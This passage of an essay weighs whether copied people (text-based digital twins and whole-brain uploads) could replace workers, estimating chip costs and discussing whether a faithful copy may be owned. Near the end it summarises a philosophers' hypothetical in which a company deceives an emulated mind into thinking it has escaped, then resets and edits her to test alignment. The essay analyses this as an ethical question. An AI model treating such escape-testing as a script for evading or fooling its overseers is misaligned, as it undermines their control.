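| Demographic facts, such as age and party | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Giving everyone the most common answer earns a normalised score of 75 per cent without using any information about the individual, so it makes more sense to measure a score of 92 per cent from that baseline than to read it as nine-tenths of a person. Before normalisation, the most common answer scored 20.2 points below the person's own consistency. The interview and survey data closed 13.5 of those points, or about two-thirds of the gap.

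Park and colleagues checked whether the copies resembled their originals more than they resembled a generic copy made with no personal data. Copies built from only demographic facts failed, matching the generic copy 75 per cent of the time and the real person 61 per cent. Copies built from the interview and survey answers passed, matching the generic copy 64 per cent of the time and the real person 73 per cent.

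The extra data didn't help with the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed copies were wrong by an average of 0.29, about the same as predicting the group's average choice for everyone (0.28). The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between rounds. Five short games are a small sample of behaviour, but an employer would want to know what the accountant does when money is at stake, as well as what the accountant thinks about religion. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the authors co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

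### Why a high score can go with a weak copy

Suppose five accountants rate their willingness to take on a risky client from 1 to 7, and answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If each accountant's copy answers 4, the copies are wrong by 1.2 points on average. Dividing by the six-point range and subtracting from 1 gives an accuracy of 0.80, yet the copies' answers give no information about which accountants are more willing than others. If the copies instead answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, respectively, accuracy rises only to 0.83, but the copies rank the accountants perfectly.

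Correlation across people measures this second ability, and digital twins have done badly on it. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They compared 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, with the predictions of each person's twin.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
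|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers raised their accuracy by 0.014 compared with giving them no information about that person. It more than doubled the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's, but only to a level that Peng and colleagues compare to the link between height and intelligence. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

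Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, rebuilt 12 behavioural studies from the same pool of people and found a similar pattern: the twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling a set of simulated answers among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged while removing all the information about individuals. That loss might not matter to a pollster, but it would matter to a firm that wants a copy of a particular accountant.

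Park's copies probably did better partly because the test questions resembled the material the copies were made from. People's attitudes predict their other attitudes well, while the Columbia studies asked about new situations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise shows that twins built on four different models matched people's personality answers less well when they had less closely related psychological data.

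Better models may not fix this. Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation in any set-up was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other people's answers to the same question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers from one person may not contain much information about how that person will respond to a new situation.

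Casual writing seems to contain even less information about a person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. Answers based on the posts weren't consistently better than answers produced without them, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old. But GPT-4 could often answer in character when the researchers told it someone's trait scores, so at least part of the difficulty was inferring those traits from the posts.

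### Copies of employees and experts at work

Few studies have examined copies doing a job. At a gaming media company in Shandong, an AI clone of a former employee, made with his consent, answers routine questions, organises spreadsheets and prepares presentations. China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* cites a source at the company who said the clone isn't as smart as the man. That is one anonymous opinion, and most office assistants built on language models can do the same tasks.

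A person's writing style is fairly easy to copy. Choudhury (2024) trained an AI on a chief executive's past messages and asked employees which answers came from the AI. They identified its answers 59 per cent of the time, somewhat better than chance. This shows that the AI could write like the chief executive, but not that it would make the same decisions.

Some individual judgment carries over. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a model predicted how a particular person would compare AI answers. Without examples of that person's earlier judgments, it was right 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. Adding examples improved its predictions for most people, and four to eight worked best.

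Evidence that a copied expert makes the work better is harder to find. *mimeo* (2026) compiled named experts' public work into files, loaded the files into AI agents and gave the agents eight software-engineering tasks, such as reviewing code and planning an experiment. Judges compared the quality of the advice, and no difference remained significant after statistical correction. The tasks weren't tailored to the experts, and the models had probably learned from such well-known work in training. Material that wasn't in the training data, such as an obscure accountant's private notes on spotting fraud, might add more.

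Changing the model did make a clear difference in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then bargained for each of them. In two of four parallel markets, the company randomly assigned people either its strongest model at the time or its smallest. The stronger model completed about two more deals per person. It sold one person's broken bicycle for $65, while the smaller model sold it to the same buyer for $38.

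Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively had also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic adjusted for those prices, the instructions had no statistically significant effect. So the employees supplied the goods, the prices and the wishes, while most of the bargaining skill came from the model. One agent matched its owner's taste closely enough to buy him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. This was a small pilot run by the company that sells the models, but random assignment makes the comparison between models fairly convincing.

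### Taking the accountant out of the copy

Suppose the firm builds its copy from a strong language model and twenty years of the accountant's emails and notes, then deletes the emails and notes. Nobody has run this exact test, but the studies suggest roughly what would happen.

| Request | With the accountant's files | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an ordinary tax return | Competent | About as competent |
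| Explain how surgeons remove an appendix | Competent, though the accountant couldn't do it | Competent |
| Reassure a nervous client | Sounds like the accountant | Polite and generic |
| Rule on a doubtful expense | Leans the accountant's way, if the files show one | Gives a typical answer |
| Recall what a client agreed to in March | Correct, if someone wrote it down | No idea |

If the firm deletes the accountant's files but keeps the model, it loses a lot, especially if its clients are attached to the accountant. The model can still do accounts, write letters and learn about a new tax from a document, whereas the files can't do any work without it. If the firm replaced the accountant's files with a plumber's, the copy could still complete a tax return.

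An upload would have no separate model to fall back on. Without what the accountant had learned, it would be an untrained brain.

The copy's extra knowledge also makes it less like the original. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions where their originals made mistakes. A faithful copy of an accountant who doesn't know medicine wouldn't know it either, even though an employer might be glad to have the extra knowledge.

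Even the successful predictions depend heavily on information about other people. In an example from Park and colleagues, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor, although the participant never says so. When they fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' data and answers, its accuracy at predicting each person rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent.

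So today's copies are engineered AI with a person's manner and some of that person's knowledge and preferences. They may have general intelligence, but it isn't copied from the person.

### Whether enough data could pin down a mind

The best reply is that these studies used very little data. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) describes current workplace copies as snapshots and argues that companies have a commercial incentive to keep collecting data throughout a worker's career. Suppose a firm recorded every message, correction and hesitation for twenty years, and also gave the accountant unusual cases chosen to distinguish between rival explanations of the earlier behaviour. Each response would rule out some of the minds that could have produced the other responses.

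Some simple machines can be copied completely from their behaviour. Under favourable conditions, an engineer who knows the maximum number of internal states and can try enough inputs can work out the machine's rules without opening it, though the states may be labelled differently. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the result would be an emulation.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, goes further and judges a copy's identity only by whether an observer can tell it from the original. This test is harder to pass with a spouse over ten years than with a stranger over ten minutes. Like Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, it lets the copy differ from the original as the original might have differed from itself. Brunet still expects copies to fail the test over long periods if they know someone can reset them, because they may not act like people who have to live with their mistakes.

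A brain is much harder to specify than a simple machine. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 60 years produces about 350 million words. At a generous 10 bits a word, that is one bit for roughly every 30,000 synapses. A defender of such copies can answer that the language model already supplies what people have in common, so the data only have to specify how the accountant differs. That is a good answer, and a copy made this way might predict nearly all of the accountant's professional decisions.

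But more of the same kind of data soon stops helping much. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Peng and colleagues cut the personal data they used to about a tenth of its length and got very similar results. Recordings of what people actually do might be more informative than interviews, though nobody has shown that they would reveal the process behind the behaviour. Adding them to a prompt wouldn't give the language model the accountant's way of thinking, because a prompt doesn't change the model's own rules.

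Some of what is in a mind may also never affect behaviour, like the ten-digit number that the accountant memorised and told nobody.

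## What an hour of a copy's work would cost

Running the accountant's text-based copy costs about as much as any other use of the language model behind it. An upload's owner would have to run a model of a whole brain for as long as the copy worked. The economic case for copied workers depends on that model being cheap to run.

### How copying would push down wages

High wages in a trade normally fall slowly because newcomers need years of training. Hanson argues that copying removes this delay.

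1. Investors pay for a scan and for training. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggests training a few candidates intensely and copying only the best. He guesses that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and its millionth copy thousands or less.
2. The lawyer agrees to a copy if its earnings would give it a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the lawyer might agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware.
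3. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls. As long as it stays above the lowest income this lawyer would accept, making another copy still pays.
4. Copying stops when the wage reaches that minimum. Many other lawyers have lost their work by then, though there are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them are the same person.

An upload needs computers, electricity and cooling, but no food or rent, so the minimum it must earn could be very low. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts wages "near the full cost of the computer hardware needed to run em brains". The passage assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. A few willing lawyers would satisfy the first assumption. The second is less certain, because Hanson expected some families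 of copies to control their numbers so they could charge enough to recover their training costs, as software companies do.

The lowest price at which an owner could sell a copy's work without losing money is roughly

cost per hour of work = (k × p) / s + F / (N × H).

- k is the number of chips the copy runs on, and p is the hourly rent for one chip.
- s is the copy's speed, with 1 for human speed.
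- F is the one-off cost of scanning and training.
- N is the number of copies, and H is the number of hours each one works.

If scanning and training cost $10 billion, and 100,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, the one-off cost adds only $10 to each hour. This is why Hanson, in an interview with Gizmodo, could talk about training one good lawyer and making a billion copies. But copying doesn't reduce the first term, the cost of running each copy, and competition can push the price down only to that cost.

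In a longer critique on Econlib (2016), Caplan accepts the technology for the sake of argument but disputes much of the rest. *The Age of Em* bases its predictions about copies on how people usually behave, but Caplan expects employers to copy only a tiny group of humble workaholics who serve without complaint, so ordinary human behaviour would be a poor guide. This objection does not weaken the wage argument and may even strengthen it, since docile copies would accept lower pay. Caplan also rejects Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month, because zoning rules, scarce resources and any crucial task that copies do badly would slow growth.

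One reader asked why anyone would leave a copy running after it had finished a task. Hanson replied that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. A copy doing such a job has to be able to learn, so it costs more to run.

People who were never copied might do well at first. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson describes machines that initially take only the few jobs they do best, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Later the machines take most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

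### Karnofsky's digital people

Copying might also change how fast the whole economy grows. Holden Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* starts with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes an instant copy of whoever walks into it. He argues that copying would restore a loop that held for most of history, in which more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more output, and more output supported more people. The loop broke when richer people began having fewer children, and growth settled down to a steady rate.

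In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of output, every 10 units are enough to create one more copy, and the people's ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent. The following year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, and growth speeds up from there.

*The Duplicator* is about copying flesh-and-blood people. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky applies the argument to simulated people, who could also run faster than humans, perhaps by thousands or millions of times. Someone learning a skill could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different approach, and then copy the most successful. A temporary copy could finish a task and retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to keep the cost down. Karnofsky doesn't think the lack of a human body would matter much, because digital people could do everything needed to build more computers,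 which would support more digital people.

In the worked example, making a copy costs ten years of one person's output, but the example includes no separate running cost. That omission is harmless if upkeep is low. But if each copy uses more than it produces, making more copies leaves everyone poorer and the loop never starts.

### Twenty thousand chips

A rough 2026 estimate, calculated with an AI model, puts the cost of running a copy at about $40,000 an hour. It measures computing in H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres, and assumes that each rents for $2 an hour.

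The simplest way to simulate a brain is to update every synapse 10,000 times a second. For a fairly detailed model, the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 chips, and moving the data would take more. But a neuron in the cortex fires only about one to five times a second, so nearly all the updates would change nothing. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, a few thousand chips can handle the arithmetic.

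The program still has to store every synapse where the chips can reach it quickly. The estimate is based on about 20 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, with roughly half of those bytes holding the changing quantities that learning requires. The total is 3.5 petabytes, or about 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Leaving out the weakest half of the synapses would reduce this to about 20,000 chips, but nobody has checked whether a detailed brain model would work properly without them. Zanichelli and colleagues also identify memory and the links between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

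With 20,000 chips, the copy might run at up to five times human speed. It could not reach ten times, because all the chips have to finish each tenth of a millisecond of brain time before any can start the next. At that speed, they would have 10 microseconds for each step, and the calculations alone take about 11. An hour of the copy's work would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior employee.

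Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. On this hardware, it wouldn't be. An em would need no more chips to run at five times human speed than at human speed, and it couldn't run at a thousand times human speed however many chips its owner rented. A retired copy running slowly would need almost as much memory as a busy one, unless its owner kept moving it in and out of cheaper storage. Chips designed specifically for emulation, which Hanson expects, might do better.

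Even $40,000 an hour may be too low, because that estimate assumes software that nobody has yet made work at this scale. The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons used 14,000 chips and ran about 120 times slower than a real brain. If those chips had rented for $2 an hour, each hour of brain time would have cost about $3.4 million, even though the simulated neurons were simpler than those in the estimate.

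Chip rents have also risen. According to the Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius set its price at $4.50 an hour from October. At that price, 20,000 chips would cost $90,000 an hour. Someone renting that many would presumably get a discount, but the cost would still be hundreds of times the employee's.

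The high running cost also makes the scan more expensive per hour of work, because it limits how many copies can run. If the world had computing power equal to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, as the estimate supposes, all of it could run only 2,000 copies. If each copy worked 10,000 hours, the $10 billion for scanning and training would add $500 to the cost of every hour, which alone is more than the employee costs.

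### How much detail would have to go

At human speed and $2 an hour per chip, a copy would cost the same as the $200-an-hour employee if it needed only 100 chips, 1/200 of the estimate. If it could still run five times faster than a person, it could use 500 chips for the same cost per hour of work.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives some reason to think that far fewer chips might be enough. After consulting more than 30 experts and comparing several methods of estimating the brain's computing power, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that a brain simulation needs, so 15 of them would provide that much computing power for $30 an hour.

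But Carlsmith's figure doesn't include memory, and it assumes the right software exists, which may be very hard to create. It is also an estimate of what it takes to match human performance, which is easier than copying a particular human. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, or about one bit for every 18 synapses. The $30 copy is possible only if the petabytes of stored connections can be compressed more than a thousandfold without losing what makes the accountant good at the job.

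The uncertainty about processing is also large. Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. The low end would need less than one chip, and the high end would need about 1,500 chips, which would cost about $3,000 an hour.

Hanson's 1994 essay, which first described copied workers, did include memory. It assumed, as an example, that running a brain model takes 10^15 instructions a second, much like Carlsmith's figure, and 10^15 bits of fast memory. That much memory is 125 terabytes, which would fill nearly 1,600 H100s. Even with the essay's figures, then, an hour of a copy's work would cost about $3,100 on these chips.

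In "Lena", the engineers losslessly compress Acevedo's scan to 6.75 tebibytes, which would fit in the memory of 93 H100s. If we ignore the computation he would need, running him would cost $186 an hour, slightly less than the employee costs. The file size is fictional, but qntm chose one at which the business would be just about viable.

| Basis for the number of chips | H100s | Hourly cost at $2 a chip | Hourly cost at $4.50 a chip |
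|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, with learning | 40,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| The weakest half of the synapses left out | 20,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Memory in Hanson's 1994 example | 1,563 | $3,126 | $7,034 |
| Break-even with a $200 employee at $2 a chip | 100 | $200 | $450 |
| Acevedo's compressed file in "Lena" | 93 | $186 | $419 |
| Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, ignoring memory | 15 | $30 | $68 |

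All the figures in the table assume that the copy runs at human speed. The cost varies more than a thousandfold, mostly depending on how much of the brain's detail the copy keeps. If a person's skills survive when engineers reduce each synapse to a fraction of a bit, or replace whole groups of neurons with something simpler, copied labour could be cheap. If those skills depend on finer chemistry, the copy will need even more than 40,000 chips.

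Cheaper hardware could also close the gap. If the cost of a given amount of memory halved every two years, a 200-fold reduction would take about 15 years. But prices may not fall that fast. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than at the start of 2026. Cheaper chips would also make engineered AI cheaper.

### The price of engineered AI

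As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An instance of a leading model needs perhaps 8 to 16 H100s, which would cost $16 to $32 an hour at an hourly rate of $2 per chip. One instance can usually serve several users at once. The 20,000 chips needed to run one copied accountant could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances.

Suppose a client wants a 2,000-word memo on a change in tax law. That is about 3,000 tokens, the pieces of words AI companies use to measure text. Leading models in 2026 typically charge $10 to $30 per million tokens, so an AI's memo would cost 3 to 9 cents, or somewhat more if the model does a lot of reading and reasoning first. If the copied accountant needs three hours, the same memo costs between $24,000 and $120,000. The AI might make mistakes that the accountant wouldn't, but even with an hour of corrections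 by a human expert at $200, its memo would cost less than a hundredth of the copy's lowest price.

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models this competition. In his model, either people or computers can do a given kind of work, and a computer needs α units of computing power to do one unit of it. Once AI can do every kind of work and computing power is abundant, a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Wages stay above zero because human work frees computing power for other uses, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

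An upload is one way of turning computing power into work, and its α is extremely high. Employers would choose the system with the lowest α, so engineered AI would set the wage. Hanson's argument that competition pushes wages down to the cost of computing would still hold, but copied people would mostly be too expensive to compete.

Copies might have a better chance in physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that tasks people find effortless, such as seeing and handling objects, often take enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics takes relatively little. If that keeps robots clumsy, physical jobs could stay with humans for a long time. A copied plumber would already know how to reach behind a sink, but it would need a robot body good enough to use that knowledge. Even then, the customer could hire the original plumber for far less than $8,000 an hour.

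### Why copies would probably come second

In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that uploads would come first, but conceded that if people had loyal human-level AI, there would be hardly any point in working except for pleasure. AI already does a great deal of paid work, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Very capable AI could speed up the research, and Karnofsky expects it could quickly lead to digital people. But the copies would come after the AI, and some of the steps would take time. Neurons that researchers grow to study learning take one to three months to mature. Chemically preparing a human brain for scanning takes several weeks, and finishing the scan within a year might require 16,000 microscopes. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a person's brain. The estimate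 that gives $40,000 an hour puts the total delay after AGI at six months if everything works the first time, and more likely over a year. Engineered AI would keep improving during that delay.

### When only a particular person will do

Some people's time is worth far more than $200 an hour. Karnofsky imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, working at every level of the company, and copies of Beyoncé making as many albums as the market could support. At 2,000 hours of work a year, $8,000 to $40,000 an hour comes to $16 million to $80 million a year. A few executives and entertainers earn that much, so copying them could conceivably be profitable even without compression.

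But they earn that much partly because they are scarce, and copying would make them less so. A thousandth copy of Beyoncé might sell few albums. A much cheaper text-based copy of an executive might also be good enough for many purposes. An upload makes more sense when the job depends on something in one person's head that was never written down. For example, a novelist's copy might finish a book the novelist left incomplete at death, or doctors might test a psychiatric drug on a model of their patient's own brain.

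People who want to go on living might pay for their own uploads without expecting them to earn anything. At $40,000 an hour, running an upload continuously at human speed would cost about $350 million a year.

### Compression, or a halt to AI

A breakthrough in compression would change these figures most. Engineers might run the full emulation and train a much smaller neural network to reproduce its activity. A year of emulation at human speed would cost about $350 million, but that would add only 35 cents to each hour of work if 100,000 compressed copies each worked 10,000 hours. Matching the accountant's next few seconds of thought could be fairly easy, but matching how the accountant's memories and opinions change over years would be much harder. Engineers might have to run the full emulation for years to observe those changes.

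A compressed copy may be only a simulation, in which case the firm has spent a lot of money building another engineered AI. It might still be worth having if the scan captured professional judgment that twenty years of emails didn't. But engineers who could shrink a brain a thousandfold would probably also know how to leave out parts an accounting firm doesn't need, such as the accountant's phobias, and each omission would make the copy less like the person.

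If governments banned only more powerful AI models, copies would still have to compete with the AI of December 2026, which is already far cheaper. Copies would gain much more from a ban that also covered existing systems but exempted uploads. It would free millions of chips and lower the cost of renting them, but it might also delay the first upload, because researchers use AI to trace neurons through brain scans.

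Hanson doubts that legal limits on cheap machine workers would hold without harsh worldwide enforcement, because the profits would create a black market. A black market is more plausible for workers that run on 15 chips than for workers that each need a data centre. Until someone finds a way to compress them, copied people would be among the easiest illegal workers to detect.

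## Whether a faithful copy could be owned and used as a machine

A copy that could resign would be a poor substitute for a machine, even at only $30 an hour. A firm can run a computer it has bought all night, sell it or scrap it without its consent. Whether the firm could treat the accountant's copy the same way depends on a short argument.

1. A faithful copy keeps whatever gives the original moral status, which means mattering for one's own sake.
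2. Nobody may own a being with the moral status of a human adult, or make it work without its consent.
3. So nobody may own a faithful copy or make it work without its consent, and it isn't available in the way a machine is.

The firm could still hire the copy, but it would then have an employee, and it has those already.

### What the copy keeps

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They think there could be artificial beings that don't differ from humans in any relevant way, and that those beings would deserve similar consideration. They don't settle which properties are relevant. A follower of Kant might choose the ability to reason, and a utilitarian the capacity for pleasure and pain. But they propose that only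 psychological and social properties matter directly, so what a being is made of matters only if it affects those properties.

Their argument covers any artificial being with human-like reasoning and feelings, however people make it. An upload is an especially good candidate because its makers are trying to eliminate psychological differences from a human. An engineer who says the copy has no moral status because it lacks some mental property is also admitting that the copy isn't fully faithful.

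The copy would lack the accountant's marriage, passport and friends, so it might start with less status if social relationships count. The difference can't be very big, though, because a human who arrives in a foreign country without papers or friends is still a person. Schwitzgebel and Garza also think that making such a being creates a relationship somewhat like a parent's with a child, so its makers would owe it more than they owe a human stranger.

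Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest two principles that support the first premise. Under these principles, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The principles apply to an upload only if it is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman believe a sufficiently accurate upload would be conscious, but their opponents dispute this.

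Pope Leo XIV took the opposing view on 30 October 2026, when he told AI experts at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons," according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. He said AI systems have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't mature through relationships. These reasons fit an upload less well than the AI agents he was talking about. The accountant's copy would remember maturing through relationships and might have a robot body, and nobody knows whether it would feel anything. A Catholic could still hold that God gives souls to humans and not to their copies. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that a god who cared about human consciousness and freedom would probably give a soul to the right sort of artificial being too, but that won't persuade someone with a different idea of God.

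An example from Schwitzgebel and Garza counts against the view that belonging to the human species matters in itself. They ask us to imagine discovering that some of our neighbours have always had artificial brains, though neither they nor their friends suspected it. It would be cruel to start treating those neighbours as lesser beings. The example is convincing if their experiences are like ours, but it doesn't help to show that an upload's experiences would be like ours.

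Copying might itself make a moral difference. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), suggests that deleting an emulation is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, because someone can restore it from a backup. He conjectures that nobody could make such a backup of a biological brain. Schwitzgebel and Garza partly agree. They think that if one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, the death seems less tragic than that of someone unique. But this argument only concerns killing. If a copy is forced to spend a year doing tax returns, a backup doesn't undo that harm. The ease of copying might justify giving copies riskier jobs, but not owning them.

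### Whether moral status rules out ownership

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should own robots, yet she accepts the second premise. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), she says that robots should be "servants you own", rather than people you own. She worries that treating robots as persons would let their owners avoid blame for what the robots do, and would divert time and money from human beings. She later stopped using the line in talks because the word "slave" inevitably brings human slavery to mind.

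Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, calls the manufactured workers in *Blade Runner* and the Czech play *R.U.R.* modified clones. She says they would inherit the problems with subordination that apes have evolved, so owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently. An upload of the accountant would inherit those problems too. Bryson expects people to own whatever they manufacture, so she thinks they shouldn't manufacture anything it would be wrong to own. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to", and on this view the firm shouldn't make the copy.

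The firm might answer that the copy owes it something because it paid to create the copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $10 a month to maintain, and an owner who would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. They compare the owner to parents who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday to afford a boat. The parents can't excuse themselves by saying he had happy years he wouldn't otherwise have had.

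The comparison with a parent works less well for upkeep, because running an upload continuously might cost $350 million a year, and no parent owes a child that much. But the firm could pause the copy and store its file, which would be far cheaper and isn't obviously the same as killing it. The copy would then depend on someone choosing to restart it.

The philosopher Steve Petersen is the main defender of using artificial people as servants. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he accepts that they could have full ethical standing but denies that their service would have to be slavery. Schwitzgebel (2025) writes in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* that Petersen compares them to a human who thinks it over and is content to wash dishes for a living. Engineers could design a person who would reach the same conclusion in the same way. Even if Petersen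 is right, his defence might cover an edited copy but not a faithful one, because nobody designed the accountant's wishes, such as the wish to go home at six.

A firm could also mistreat a copy by trying to make it reliable. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds by blending the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks Emma into believing she has escaped, to see what she will do. If she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It finds that she does paperwork best when she thinks she has just had a nap and a nice vacation, so it resets her to that state. Some ten million subjective years go by before her first, limited release.

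Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma, though they don't claim that such systems can't be made safe ethically. They designed the case to include as many wrongs as possible, so it doesn't show how a typical copy would fare. But none of the company's methods requires malice, and the operators in "Lena" use two of them, resetting and deception, for ordinary commercial reasons.

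### Five ways around the argument

A firm that accepts the argument might still look for a way to use a copy. Each of the five proposals considered here gives up some fidelity, some ownership or both.

| Proposal | Is the copy faithful? | What does the firm get? |
|---|---|---|
| The original consents in advance | Yes | A worker who may not be bound by the agreement |
| The copy shares the original's aims | Yes, though its aims may change | A volunteer |
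| The copy is paid and free to leave | Yes | An employee |
| Engineers edit the copy to be willing | No | A willing servant, whom it may still be wrong to own |
| The copy lacks experience | In its abilities, but not in having a mind | Possibly a machine it can own |

### The accountant signs in advance

Suppose the accountant agrees to a non-destructive scan and signs a contract under which the firm pays the accountant $1 million and the copy must work for ten years without pay. After the scan, both the accountant and the copy remember signing. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would have to fulfil a contract it had no part in signing.

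The firm has a problem whether or not the copy is the same person as the accountant. If the copy is someone else, the accountant had no more right to sign for it than for a twin. If the copy is the accountant, the accountant's promises bind it, but it also has the accountant's rights, including the right to quit. American courts can make an employee who breaks a contract pay damages, but they won't order the employee to do the work.

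Military service is a better precedent for the firm. Soldiers sign up for several years and can go to prison if they leave early. But they are paid, the law limits what the army can demand of them, and they signed the contract themselves.

Some of the accountant's promises should bind the copy whether or not it is the same person. The copy would remember clients' secrets, and copying should not release it from the duty to keep them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies could share responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible for what they did years ago. The labour contract is different because one person takes the payment and the other does the work. A fairer contract would be one the accountant would sign even if a coin toss after the scan decided who got the money and who had to work.

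People's beliefs about identity could affect who agrees to such terms. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, notes that some supporters of emulation think every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose termination would be a death. It also notes that you may worry more about running on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have your interests at heart if you think the upload would be you. A firm would therefore get consent more easily from people who expect the copy to be somebody else, even though, on their own view, they have the least right to consent on its behalf.

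If the scan destroys the original brain, nobody but the copy is left to enjoy the money, so the contract looks more like an ordinary promise about one's own future. Even then, the copy would have at least as good a claim to quit as the accountant had.

### The copy shares the accountant's aims

The copy might consent for itself because it wants what the original wanted. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) imagines groups of copies so committed to a shared aim that each would accept deletion to advance it. If a soldier would die for her country, a hundred million copies of her might each do the same, provided other copies could carry on her life's projects.

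Such copies might not consider deletion a great loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological connection and continuity are what matter, rather than being the same person. Someone who agrees might feel that being replaced by a copy from the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

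One respondent to the biostasis survey said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. That is true when the copy first wakes up, but it may change its mind within a year. Shulman's solution is for copies to agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values can drift. That might suit a job that takes an afternoon, but it wouldn't suit an accountant with long-standing clients, and it gives up on keeping a copy faithful for years.

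A shared aim can also set the original and the copy against each other. Both may want to spend the evening with the accountant's children, but the firm can let only one of them go home. The proposal works better for a researcher devoted to curing a disease, who might be glad to have a thousand colleagues, than for someone who does tax returns to support a family.

Even sincere consent may not make it acceptable to use a copy as a machine. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if the market rewards compliance, one unusually compliant person could make enough copies of themselves to form an enormous exploited underclass. Each copy would have agreed to its terms, but so many willing workers could leave everyone else with little power to negotiate better terms.

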